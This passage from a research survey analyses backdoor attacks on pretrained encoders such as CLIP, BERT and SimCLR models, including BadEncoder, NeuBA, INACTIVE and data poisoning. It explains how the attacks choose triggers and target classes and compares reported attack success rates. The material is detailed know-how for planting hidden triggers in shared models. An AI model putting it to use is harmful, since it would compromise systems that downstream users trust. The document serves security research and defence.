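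Attackers can improve these odds by spreading the vectors out. If a linear classifier with two classes has no constant offset, a vector v and its opposite −v always get different labels. Shen and colleagues extend this idea by dividing the vector into three blocks and filling each with either 1s or −1s, which gives eight vectors for eight triggers. On average, the triggers reached 95% of the labels in a news task with four classes, but only 68% in a task with nine. This approach needs more triggers as the number of classes grows, and the attacker still cannot tell in advance which trigger will produce which label.

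For an attacker who cannot see the classifiers, separate triggers are the dependable choice. Nobody has proved that they are necessary.

### Triggers belong to classes, not tasks

Each target class needs its own trigger, so the number of triggers can differ from the number of tasks. Tasks that share a target class can share a trigger, and a task with several target classes needs several triggers.

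| Attacker's aim | Pairs on the list | Triggers needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Truck" in one task | 1 | 1 |
| "Truck" in three tasks | 3 | 1 |
| "Airplane", "horse" and "truck" in one task | 3 | 3 |
| "Priority sign", "digit one" and "truck", each in its own task | 3 | 3 |

The formal setup makes the case in the second row easy to miss. Jia and colleagues assign a separate trigger to each pair of task and target class, so "truck" in three tasks would get three triggers that all map images to about the same place in the encoder's feature space. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, assign triggers the same way for CorruptEncoder, an attack that plants altered pictures in the training data. But they also aimed one trigger at hunting dogs and found that it worked in three tasks that contained this class. Wang, Liu and colleagues got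 a similar result with sunflowers in three collections of photographs.

The tasks have to share a location in embedding space, which a shared class name does not guarantee. "Crane" may mean a bird in one task and a machine in another. Even when the meaning is the same, satellite images of trucks may lie far from street-level photographs of trucks, so a reference image of one kind may be useless for the other.

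Conversely, classes with different names can share a trigger if one contains the other. A picture that the encoder places among Samoyeds should get the label "Samoyed" from a classifier for dog breeds and "dog" from a classifier that separates cats from dogs. A trigger for dogs in general is less certain to work for both, because a picture placed in the middle of all dogs could get any breed from the first classifier. In one test, Wang, Liu and colleagues used separate triggers for "dog" in one task and "Samoyed" in another, but by this reasoning the Samoyed trigger might have worked for both.

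### What "task-agnostic" means

Many papers call an attack on a pretrained model "task-agnostic", but the term does not always mean the same thing. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their attack, TransTroj, task-agnostic in the sense that it is effective for any downstream task. They require the classifier to assign every triggered image to the target class when the task includes that class, but set no requirement for tasks that lack it.

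In a comparison of attacks, they also list BadEncoder as task-agnostic and as needing no knowledge of specific tasks. The attacker in Jia and colleagues' paper does begin by choosing downstream tasks, but in practice this choice only determines the target class and the reference images. The BadEncoder losses use no training data from the task, and the finished trigger should work in any other task that contains the class and places it in the same region. BadEncoder therefore fits the definition, but the label could mislead readers into thinking that the attacker need not consider tasks at all.

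In the same comparison, NeuBA counts as only "partially" task-agnostic, because its fixed vectors may miss the class the attacker wants. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues call it universal, because it needs no knowledge of the task. The disagreement is over whether such an attack must let the attacker choose the label in advance. NeuBA can influence a task the attacker never considered, which BadEncoder can do only by accident, but NeuBA gives the attacker less control over the outcome.

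An attack can more easily qualify as task-agnostic if the attacker does not choose a specific outcome. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes an attack on speech models as task-agnostic because the trigger made every downstream model perform significantly worse. In speech recognition, performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The attacker does not have to locate a class in the embedding space, because almost any displaced embedding will lower performance.

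Attacks on models that describe pictures avoid the problem in another way. Liu and Zhang assume that the attacker doesn't know which model someone will build on the encoder or what tasks it will perform. Their trigger makes the encoder represent an input like a chosen target image. The attacker can still predict what the answer will describe, because the model produces open-ended text rather than choosing from a fixed set of classes that might not include the target.

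*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that stays dormant until the user retrains the encoder. The paper avoids the ambiguity by calling its attacker "task-conditioned", meaning that the attacker must anticipate the family of tasks and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect a small dataset that resembles the user's. The paper does not claim that the attack transfers to arbitrary unrelated tasks.

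### What the attacker has to know and do

Before releasing the encoder, the attacker has to guess which classes its users will care about. Traffic signs are easy to guess because they are public and standardised, but the categories a factory uses to sort its own parts are much harder because only its staff know them. An encoder that thousands of people download will probably be used for some task with common classes such as "dog" or "truck", but the attacker cannot count on reaching a particular company's system.

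The attacker also needs a small number of reference images of each class. BadEncoder uses one by default, CorruptEncoder three and TransTroj ten. The harder part is finding images that the future classifier will recognise, and for a private category the attacker may find none.

Once the encoder is in use, the attacker has to match the trigger to the system under attack. If a road sign carries the trigger for trucks, the encoder moves the picture to the truck region, where the traffic-sign classifier will return a label the attacker did not choose. The sign may still go unrecognised, which could be harmful enough, but the attacker does not control the result. Putting all three triggers on the same picture does not reliably solve this, since L0 contains only pictures with one trigger each and does not specify where a picture with three should go.

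An attacker who can query the finished system needs to plan less in advance. Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company builds a spam filter on the altered language model and offers it as an online service. The attacker sends in texts with different triggers, sees which label each one produces, and keeps the trigger that makes spam pass as ordinary mail. This works well with two labels and a public service, but trial and error is a poor substitute for a good reference image when there are dozens of classes or when the attacker cannot query the system, as with a camera inside a vehicle.

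## Experiments on encoders whose weights were edited

Jia and colleagues first attacked two encoders that they had trained themselves with SimCLR. Both were ResNet-18 networks, which are small by current standards. They trained one on CIFAR10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and the other on STL10, a similar dataset that shares nine of those classes.

For each test, they altered an encoder using one trigger and one target class, froze it, and trained a small classifier on its embeddings. The classifier had to recognize German traffic signs (43 classes), digits from house numbers (10 classes), or images from whichever of CIFAR10 and STL10 the encoder had not been trained on. Every image was 32×32 pixels, and the trigger was always the white square. The running example is the first row of the table.

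| Encoder trained on | Task and target class | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Baseline success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Traffic signs, "priority sign" | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers, "one" | 58.50% | 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10, "truck" | 76.14% | 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| STL10 | Traffic signs, "priority sign" | 76.12% | 76.63% | 1.67% | 95.04% |
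| STL10 | House numbers, "one" | 55.35% | 65.59% | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10, "airplane" | 86.77% | 86.55% | 12.30% | 98.51% |

### Success rates and their baselines

The attack success rates all lie between 95.04% and 99.73%, but the baselines range from 1.67% to 46.11%. The two highest baselines are for the house-number dataset. Jia and colleagues attribute them to the choice of target, "one", which is the most common digit in that dataset. This can only be part of the reason, since ones make up about a fifth of the test digits. The clean classifier must also label many other digits "one" when they carry a white square, which is plausible because it classifies little more than half of the unmarked digits correctly.

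The backdoor can work well even when the baseline is high. With the CIFAR10 encoder, the clean classifier already labels 37.53% of the marked digits "one", which leaves 62.47% for the backdoor to convert. The attack failed on 0.86% of all digits. Even if every failure fell within that 62.47%, the backdoor converted 98.6% of the group. The same calculation gives at least 98.6% for traffic signs and 99.7% for STL10. With the STL10 encoder, the lower bounds are 95.0% for traffic signs, 95.6% for house numbers and 98.3% for CIFAR10.

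House numbers and traffic signs score about the same on this measure, and both score below the everyday photographs. That order makes sense if the trigger works best on pictures like those the attacker trained on, which were also photographs of animals and vehicles.

The results did not depend much on the training settings. Jia and colleagues changed the length of training, the learning rates and the size of the classifier one at a time, with STL10 as the task, and the success rate stayed between 93.96% and 100%. The success rate was lowest when the user's classifier was trained at ten times the default learning rate, a setting the attacker cannot control.

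Jia and colleagues also adapted the 2019 attack by Yao and colleagues, which plants a backdoor in a "teacher" classifier, and gave it labelled pictures from the user's task. Its highest success rate was 24.16%, on house numbers, where an encoder with no backdoor scores 37.53%. Because they adapted the attack themselves, these results may understate how well it can work.

### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

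Jia and colleagues measured each altered encoder's accuracy on all three tasks, including the two that the attack did not target, and compared it with the clean encoders' accuracy. Of the 18 comparisons, the six that involve house numbers showed accuracy rising by 8.5 to 10.8 percentage points. In the other 12, accuracy changed by at most 0.71 points, rising in some and falling in others.

Nobody has explained this rise. Jia and colleagues guess that the additional training improves the encoder's features for cluttered pictures. The attack on house numbers gives this some support, since accuracy reached 69.3% with 50,000 shadow images but only 62.3% with 10,000. However, much of the training penalises the encoder for changing the embeddings of clean pictures, so it would be surprising if it improved the features.

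The effect also varies with the encoder and the attack. On an altered copy of CLIP, house-number accuracy fell from 70.60% to 70.27%. Zhang and colleagues, who designed a later attack called INACTIVE, tested DRUPE, another visible-patch attack, on an encoder trained on STL10. House-number accuracy rose from 55.35% to 75.64%.

A gain this large is as much a sign of tampering as a loss would be. But a user would notice it only by building a second classifier on a trusted copy of the encoder, and few people investigate a model because it does better than expected.

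### Removing one loss at a time

Jia and colleagues repeated the attack from the CIFAR10 encoder to STL10, leaving out one loss term at a time to find out what each contributes. Clean accuracy was 76.14% and the baseline success rate was 10.38%.

| Loss terms used | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without L0, which draws triggered images to the reference image | 76.48% | 9.48% |
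| Without L1, which holds the reference image in place | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without L2, which holds clean images in place | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L0 there is no backdoor, and the success rate is close to the baseline.

Without L1, the reference image's embedding can drift, but the attack still works more than half the time. L2 may partly compensate here. The target class is "truck", and L2 keeps the embeddings of the shadow dataset's thousands of trucks in place, so the embedding of a reference photograph of a truck is likely to stay near them. The dataset's animals and vehicles include nothing similar to a priority sign, so L1 might matter more in the running example, but Jia and colleagues report this test only for trucks.

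Without L2, accuracy fell by 26 points and the backdoor also stopped working. The backdoor's failure is less intuitive than the drop in accuracy, because L2's role is to protect clean behaviour.

This happens because the attack relies on the user's classifier. Without L2, the embeddings of many clean images can collapse towards that of the reference image, as in the two-dimensional example. The user then trains a classifier on embeddings in which cats and ships may lie close to the reference truck, so it may not learn to label that location "truck". Jia and colleagues report that the classifier misclassified the reference image. Triggered images may still land beside it, but they no longer get the label the attacker wanted.

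This explanation doesn't account for the 9.09% success rate, which should be near zero if all triggered images landed on a point with one wrong label. Perhaps the embeddings were so crowded that tiny differences decided the label, and triggered images close to one another still got different labels.

### The reference image and the shadow images

The success rates above depend on the user's classifier recognising the reference image. In the test with three truck photographs, the success rate with a single photograph ranged from 0.23% to 99.73%. The backdoored classifier's accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 75.3% and 76.2% whichever photographs Jia and colleagues used.

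Three photographs are too few to estimate how often a randomly chosen photograph would work, but the accuracy of the user's classifier gives a rough idea. When a classifier reads only 58% of house numbers correctly, there is a considerable risk that it will misread the single picture of a "one" that an attacker picks.

The shadow dataset has a smaller but uneven effect. Jia and colleagues attacked the CIFAR10 encoder using shadow datasets from three sources, each with 10,000 images. The table gives the attack success rates.

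| Task | Images the encoder had learned from | Other CIFAR10 images | Photographs of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.19% | 97.52% | 93.27% |
| House numbers | 98.30% | 98.06% | 84.80% |
| STL10 | 99.55% | 99.43% | 98.15% |

The attacker evidently doesn't need the encoder's own training images, since using other pictures of the same kind lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. Using food photographs lowered it more. When the task was classifying house numbers, the success rate understates the drop, because the clean classifier already calls some digits "one". Among the digits it would not have called "one", the backdoor failed on up to 24% with food photographs, compared with at most 3% with CIFAR10 images.

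These results matter for a third party who republishes someone else's encoder and may not have its training data. Using shadow images that poorly match the training images can weaken the attacker's trigger, but does not always do so. Jia and colleagues used CIFAR10 as the shadow dataset in their attack on CLIP because OpenAI had not released the training data, and every success rate was above 99%. It is unclear whether the attack worked so well because CLIP is easier to alter in this way or because CIFAR10 images are more varied than photographs of food.

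### Copies of encoders from Google and OpenAI

Jia and colleagues also attacked two encoders in public use: the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google trained on ImageNet. They downloaded the clean versions and planted the backdoors in their own copies. Their results are not evidence that the files Google or OpenAI distribute contain a backdoor.

| Encoder and classifier | Task | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Baseline success rate | Attack success rate |
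|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained | Traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google, trained | STL10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| Google, trained | House numbers | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained | Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained | STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained | House numbers | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
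| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The results of the six tests with trained classifiers were at least as good for the attacker as those on the small encoders, and no task lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy. So larger encoders and far larger training sets did not protect the models. The attacker also needed little data. For Google's encoder, the shadow dataset was 1% of ImageNet's training images, or about 13,000 pictures.

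Two of the three zero-shot classifiers were poor to begin with, with clean accuracies of 11.73% on house numbers and 29.83% on traffic signs. The attack's success rate on traffic signs still rose from 1.96% to 99.82%, which shows that the attacker controlled the encoder. But only the STL10 classifier was accurate enough to have users whom the attack could harm.

For zero-shot classifiers, Jia and colleagues also changed the target classes from "priority sign" and "one" to "stop sign" and "zero", and they do not say why. The choice could matter a great deal with such weak classifiers, because the attack needs a reference image that the classifier labels correctly.

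### Less visible triggers

A white square is easy to spot, so most later work on editing weights tries to hide the trigger. Replacing the square with a faint pattern from earlier research is not enough. Zhang and colleagues ran BadEncoder with WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the picture, on encoders trained on CIFAR10 and STL10. The success rate averaged 10.93% over six combinations of encoder and task, about what one might expect with no backdoor. Two photo filters used as triggers did little better, averaging 21.46% and 25.90%.

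INACTIVE avoids the problem by training a second network to produce the trigger. This network makes small colour changes that differ from image to image and learns to keep them distinct from the colour distortions used in self-supervised training. The average success rate was 99.09%. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training this network to bring triggered images closer to the reference image, success on CIFAR10 fell from 99.58% to 10.22%, although the encoder still trained with all three of BadEncoder's terms. Unlike a white square, a faint trigger apparently has to be fitted to the encoder.

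Two other attacks use triggers that vary with the picture. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) hides a short string of text in each picture with a digital watermarking technique, then alters the encoder with BadEncoder's losses. DSBA, by Wang, Hasan and colleagues, alternates between improving a trigger generator and altering the encoder. The DSBA experiments also include an encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table compares the attacks on the task each one targeted.

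| Attack | Combinations of encoder and task | Average success rate | Lowest and highest | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (2021) | 6 | 98.12% | 95.04% to 99.73% | 0.22 points |
| GhostEncoder (2023) | 6 | 61.91% | 24.41% to 96.57% | 16.92 points |
| INACTIVE (2024) | 6 | 99.09% | 97.97% to 99.76% | 2.69 points |
| DSBA (2026) | 9 | 96.02% | 93.14% to 99.67% | 2.47 points |

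GhostEncoder's success rate differed sharply between datasets, which its average obscures. The attack worked on STL10 and CIFAR10, with success rates of 96.57% and 90.28%. It succeeded on only about two thirds of traffic signs, and with the CIFAR10 encoder it cut traffic-sign accuracy from 81.84% to 64.92%, a drop many users would notice. It barely worked on house numbers, with success rates of 24.41% against a baseline of 20.98% for one encoder and 27.82% against 19.18% for the other. House-number accuracy also fell with both encoders, so the rise that Jia and colleagues saw does not follow from their loss functions alone.

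Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang, Hasan and colleagues list baselines beside their success rates. This makes little difference for most tasks, because a clean classifier's baseline would rarely exceed about 12%, but it matters for house numbers, where the baseline could be anywhere from 20% to nearly 50%.

The accuracy losses are also hard to compare. Four research groups measured clean accuracy on house numbers with a SimCLR encoder based on CIFAR10, and they got 58.50%, 61.52%, 61.72% and 65.43%. This spread of about seven points is larger than every loss in the table except GhostEncoder's, so a difference of one or two points between attacks from different papers means very little.

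### When other groups repeat an attack

Results for the same attack can differ greatly between papers. Wang, Yin and colleagues include BadEncoder in their comparison. Their three success rates for the CIFAR10 encoder match the original ones to the hundredth of a percent, which suggests that they copied those figures from the original paper. Their figures for the STL10 encoder are new and lower than the originals: 94.35% instead of 98.51% on CIFAR10, 88.36% instead of 95.04% on traffic signs, and 23.37% instead of 97.64% on house numbers.

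The house-number result is below its baseline of 34.48%, so the trigger made the label "one" less likely than with the unedited encoder. The truck photograph with a success rate of 0.23% had the same effect. A misread reference image would explain both results, though Wang, Yin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

Wang, Hasan and colleagues report a similar gap for an earlier version of INACTIVE, then called IMPERATIVE. Over the six combinations that both groups tested, its success rate averaged 80.2% in their experiments and 99.1% in those of Zhang and colleagues. For GhostEncoder, their results were lower than the original ones on everyday photographs (80.17% compared with 96.57% on STL10), nearly identical on traffic signs and somewhat higher on house numbers.

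Researchers proposing a new attack have little incentive to tune the older ones they compare it with, so these reruns probably understate what the older attacks can do. But an outsider's untuned attempt may be closer to what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Success rates above 95% are possible, as the original papers show, but the reruns show that they aren't guaranteed.

### Newer tests on CLIP

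Much of the work since 2025 has moved from small encoders to CLIP. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses a concept in the picture, such as an oven or an engine, as the trigger instead of an added mark. On CIFAR10, with "airplane" as the target, the attack's success rate approached 100% when the attacker retrained more than the last six layers of the encoder, and accuracy on ordinary pictures held steady. Retraining fewer layers made the attack weaker. According to the paper, this is because fewer weights have to handle both ordinary pictures and the backdoor, and because changes confined to the last layers cannot alter the encoder's deeper features enough.

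The same paper reports a 100% success rate on four versions of CLIP, but in that test "airplane" was both the trigger concept and the target label. A clean model might already have labelled many of those pictures "airplane", so without a clean-model baseline the figure is weak evidence that the backdoor worked.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a paper about detection, includes a small test that planted a backdoor in CLIP's image encoder by blending one of three patterns into pictures. The success rate depended on the pattern. It was 99.7% for random noise, 94.7% for written text and 86.1% for a triangle.

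Results disagree most on models that answer questions about pictures. Liu and Zhang tested their BadVision attack on 10,000 images from five collections and report success rates of nearly 100% on two such models. In this setting, BadEncoder averaged 2.2% on CLIP, although it had succeeded more than 99% of the time against classifiers built on CLIP. Describing the attacker's target image requires more from the encoder than selecting one of ten or 43 classes. Liu and Zhang also had a competing attack to promote, so they may have chosen poor settings for BadEncoder, which could explain part of the gap.

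Liu and Zhang also tried optimising only the pattern they added to the pictures, without changing CLIP's weights. The average similarity between triggered images and the target rose from 0.29 to 0.56, which was too little to change what the model described. At least in this test, the attacker had to alter the encoder.

### Small pictures, few classes and frozen encoders

Most of these results come from very small pictures. Google's encoder and CLIP take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, but Jia and colleagues tested them on traffic signs and house numbers enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels. The sign or digit also fills most of each picture. In images from a vehicle's camera, a sign would be a small part of a street scene, and the trigger would be even smaller and perhaps tilted or in shadow. Jia and colleagues describe the white square as physically realisable, but in their experiments they added it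 to the image files.

Jia and colleagues' single-target tests with trained classifiers also use only four target classes: "airplane", "truck", "priority sign" and "one". The largest task has 43 classes, and its target is one of the easiest to tell apart, since the German priority sign is a yellow diamond. The same collection contains eight speed-limit signs that differ only in the number. Targeting one of those, or attacking a classifier with a thousand classes, would require placing triggered images much more precisely. In the tests on everyday photographs, the encoder's training collection and the user's task share nine of their ten classes, which probably helps the attacker.

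The detailed results also come from older encoders, namely ResNet-18 networks, a Google encoder from 2020 and CLIP from 2021. They do not cover newer encoders such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Nothing in the losses limits the attack to older models, but the success rates may not carry over to newer ones, since BadEncoder's results on classifiers differed from its results on models that describe pictures.

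Freezing the encoder is the more realistic of these simplifications. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), people typically deploy CLIP as a frozen encoder in retrieval systems and in models that combine images with text. For those users, the experiments match normal practice. Users who keep training the encoder on their own data change the weights that hold the backdoor, and tests on frozen encoders cannot measure how much of the backdoor would survive.

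## Experiments with several triggers and several tasks

Each altered encoder described so far had one trigger and one target class. Jia and colleagues also ran two tests in which they planted three triggers in one encoder, each time starting from the encoder they had trained on CIFAR10. The three target classes belonged to the same task in one test and to three different tasks in the other. Both tests used a white, a green and a purple square as the triggers.

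### Three classes in one task

For the single task, STL10, the attacker used one reference image each of an airplane, a horse and a truck. The success rates were 99.73% for "airplane", 99.86% for "horse" and 100.00% for "truck". With all three backdoors in place, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 75.61%, about half a percentage point below the clean encoder's 76.14%.

All three triggers were tested on the same classifier, which gives each point in embedding space only one label. It returned a different label for each trigger, so the triggers must have moved pictures to three different regions.

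### Three tasks at once

In the other test, Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks (traffic signs, house numbers and STL10) through one encoder, using the same target classes and reference images as when they attacked each task alone.

| Task and target class | Success rate, attacked alone | Success rate, attacked together | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy, attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
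| Traffic signs, "priority sign" | 98.64% | 93.35% | 81.84% | 82.98% |
| House numbers, "one" | 99.14% | 100.00% | 58.50% | 69.74% |
| STL10, "truck" | 99.73% | 100.00% | 76.14% | 75.75% |

One altered encoder can therefore put a working backdoor into three unrelated classifiers, and accuracy on ordinary pictures drops no more than with a single trigger.

The test is weaker evidence that the three tasks needed three triggers, because each success rate measures a trigger only on its own task. The success rates would look the same if all three triggers had led to one compromise point that the three classifiers happened to label "priority sign", "one" and "truck". The loss makes this unlikely, because it pulls each trigger towards its own reference image. Ruling it out would require putting the truck trigger on traffic signs and checking that the classifier does not label them "priority sign".

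### Why the traffic-sign rate fell

The share of traffic signs on which the trigger failed rose from 1.36% to 6.65% in the joint attack. Interference between the triggers is an obvious possible cause, but the trigger used for traffic signs may also have changed. The three squares had different colours and positions, and Jia and colleagues do not say plainly which task got which. If the squares follow the order of the tasks in the results, traffic signs kept the white square in the bottom right corner, and a change of trigger cannot explain the rise. But elsewhere they list STL10 before traffic signs, and in that order traffic signs would have had the green square in the upper left corner. They also do not report how much the rate varies between runs.

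The weighting in the loss function may also explain the result. L0 averages over all pairs of trigger and reference image, so with three pairs each trigger has a third of the weight it would have alone. The same is true of L1, but L2, which preserves the encoder's output on clean images, keeps its full weight. For any one trigger, this is equivalent to raising λ2 from 1 to 3. In the tests with one trigger, the success rate on STL10 began to fall once λ2 exceeded about 1.

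That should have hurt the other two tasks as well, yet their rates rose. However, when Jia and colleagues varied the size of the white square on this encoder, 3 by 3 pixels were enough for a high success rate on house numbers and 5 by 5 on STL10, while traffic signs needed the full 10 by 10. The standard trigger was therefore only just large enough for traffic signs, so a small loss of strength could lower their rate without lowering the other two.

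In a later experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues used their attack TransTroj to put five triggers into one encoder, aimed at five classes in five tasks. The attacks succeeded between 98.21% and 99.98% of the time, even though the simulated users retrained the whole encoder. The researchers had also attacked three of these pairs of class and task individually, which allows a cleaner comparison.

| Class and task | Attacked alone | Attacked with four others |
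|---|---|---|
| "Leopard" in CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 99.89% |
| "Sunflower" in Caltech 101 | 98.68% | 98.21% |
| "Samoyed" in Oxford-IIIT Pet | 99.73% | 99.51% |

All three rates fell by less than half a point, which shows that five triggers can share an encoder with very little interference. The result may not hold for triggers that are plain coloured squares, because TransTroj fits each trigger to its target class before altering the encoder, which leaves the encoder less to learn.

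Zhang, Liu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their data-poisoning attack, CorruptEncoder. They attacked three classes separately and then together, and did the same with three tasks. They report that the joint attacks succeeded, but give the rates only in a chart.

### One trigger for a class that several tasks share

In the hunting-dog test mentioned earlier, Zhang, Liu and colleagues drew three tasks at random from ImageNet, each including African hunting dogs, and attacked all three with one trigger in one encoder. The success rates were 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1% according to the paper's text, and 89.9%, 92.7% and 90.4% according to the table it refers to, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. A clean encoder's rate on the first task was 0.4%, so almost all of the attack's success came from the backdoor.

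Each of the three classifiers had to distinguish hunting dogs from a different set of classes, and the trigger worked about equally well against all three. An attacker who targets a class therefore does not need to know the other classes in the task, at least when the encoder separates the target class from them reasonably well.

But the hunting dogs came from the same collection each time, as did the three reference images. This is the easiest form of sharing, because the class looks the same in every task. In the TransTroj experiments, Wang, Liu and colleagues tried a harder version. They downloaded reference images from the internet and tested sunflowers, leopards and kangaroos in three separate collections, CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. The nine success rates ranged from 97.24% to 100%. However, all the images were ordinary photographs, and neither experiment tried a class whose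 appearance changes sharply between tasks.

### Triggers tied to fixed vectors

The attacks above require the attacker to choose a class and find pictures of it. NeuBA, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, requires neither, because it ties triggers to fixed vectors that get their labels only when a user trains a classifier. The attacker chooses vectors that are far apart so that they are more likely to get different labels.

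In the three two-class image tasks described earlier, the triggers were six small chessboard patterns in the bottom right corner. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested two networks, VGGNet and ViT, and retrained the whole network for every task. For both networks, the success rate was 100% for each of the six labels, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was the same as without a backdoor or slightly higher.

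However, these are the best rates across several random seeds. A figure of 100% for "cat" means that some trigger made the classifier label every dog a cat in at least one training run, but an attacker may not have such a trigger in every run. If each of the six triggers were equally likely to produce either label, all six would produce the same label in about 3% of runs, and the attacker could not produce the other.

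Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, makes this problem much worse. It rescales a network's internal values according to their average and spread. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a version of VGGNet with batch normalisation layers, every trigger produced "organic" in the waste task and "give way" in the traffic-sign task, so an attacker could not produce the other label in either task. In the third task, the best rates were 54% for "cat" and 80% for "dog".

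They noticed that the values stored in these layers had become far larger than in a clean model. They suspect that the backdoor is located there and becomes biased when the user's pictures differ from the original training data. They saw the same problem in ResNet, the type of network used in most of the SimCLR experiments described earlier. With such encoders, planting several triggers may give the attacker no more choice of target than planting one.

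### Why two classes are easier than many

With two classes, the attacker can nearly guarantee a trigger for each label by using a vector v and its opposite, −v. A linear classifier with no constant offset always gives these two vectors different labels. A classifier with weights w and offset b gives them scores of w·v + b and −w·v + b. These scores have different signs, and so give different labels, whenever w·v is larger than b in absolute value.

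With more classes, opposite vectors still help, but a pair covers a smaller share of the classes. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. If there are no offsets, switching from v to −v reverses the ranking, so the class that came first now comes last. The two triggers therefore get different labels, but with ten classes, neither trigger produces the other eight. The attacker has no simple rule for choosing a next vector that produces one of those eight, because the right choice depends on weights the attacker has not seen.

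Shen and colleagues measured what share of a task's labels such triggers can produce. They tied each trigger in BERT to a predefined vector for the output that text classifiers normally read, and compared two sets of these vectors. The stepwise set starts with a vector of all −1s and changes one eighth of the entries to 1 at a time, which gives nine vectors. The corner set contains the eight three-block vectors described earlier. They planted the backdoors and trained the classifiers ten times, and recorded the average share of labels that at least one trigger produced. They then repeated the test on the nine-class task with about twice as many triggers.

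For comparison, the table includes a simple baseline that is not from the paper. If each of n triggers produced one of K labels at random, the expected share of labels reached would be 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

| Task | Classes | Vectors | Triggers | Labels reached | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | Stepwise | 9 | 75% | 92% |
| AGNews | 4 | Corner | 8 | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | Stepwise | 9 | 77.5% | 92% |
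| Subjects | 4 | Corner | 8 | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | Stepwise | 9 | 45.6% | 65% |
| YouTube | 9 | Corner | 8 | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube | 9 | Stepwise | 17 | 58% | 86% |
| YouTube | 9 | Corner | 16 | 82% | 85% |

The stepwise vectors do much worse than random labels would, probably because neighbours in the series are too alike. With nine vectors, each has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the next, so both often fall in the same class. In the corner set with eight vectors, no two have a similarity above 0.33. The corner vectors do about as well as random labels. Spreading the vectors out thus seems to keep the triggers from being assigned to only a few labels, but it gives little control beyond that.

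An attacker usually wants one particular label, and the coverage figures also give the rough odds of getting it. With eight corner triggers and nine classes, there is about one chance in three that no trigger produces the wanted label. The odds worsen quickly as the number of classes grows. By the same formula, six triggers would include the label "priority sign" in a task with 43 traffic signs only about 13% of the time, whereas an attack that uses a reference image of that sign needs only one trigger. Reaching all 43 labels by chance would take about 187 triggers on average.

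Zhang, Xiao and colleagues accept that NeuBA is hard to apply when a task has more classes than there are triggers, but argue that more classes should not weaken the link between a trigger and the label it produces. A retest by Wang, Liu and colleagues casts some doubt on the second claim. They extended NeuBA to six tasks, most of which had dozens of classes or more, and found success rates of 56% to 82% on ViT, 49% to 64% on a VGG network and only 3% to 14% on a ResNet. The ResNet result fits the trouble with batch normalisation. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and they do not explain how they chose the target label for each NeuBA trigger, which could affect the rates a great deal.

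### Detectors and segmentation models

An encoder can also be part of a system that finds objects within a picture instead of classifying the whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object's class. A segmentation model also marks which pixels belong to the object. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor designed to carry over into both kinds of system when people build them on an altered model. The trigger makes the system report an object that isn't there. If the target class is "person", for example, the detector draws a box around the trigger and labels it "person".

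A classifier, a detector and a segmentation model rely on different high-level features, so an ordinary backdoor trigger that works through the features of one may have no effect on another. One attack therefore uses a trigger drawn in the texture of the target class, because textures are among the low-level features that all three share.

The other difficulty is the background. Attackers normally paste the trigger onto ordinary pictures during training, so the model learns to associate the class with the trigger and its surroundings together. This is good enough for a classifier, which uses the whole picture. But a detector has to label the small area that the trigger covers, so it needs a strong association between the class and the trigger alone. Liu and colleagues therefore use the trigger without any background as a training picture for the target class.

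They report that backdoors planted in models trained on ImageNet carried over to detection and segmentation on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Their tests include models trained with and without labels. The attacker can either poison part of the training data or further train a published model.

In this attack, one trigger works for several kinds of task, but it still represents one class. A detector without a category for that class cannot output it. The number of triggers therefore depends on the number of target classes here too.

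An attacker with several triggers could have an advantage against a detector. A detector can return many boxes for one picture, so in principle each trigger could produce its own false object, whereas two triggers in the same picture compete in a classifier because it gives only one answer.

### Models that describe pictures

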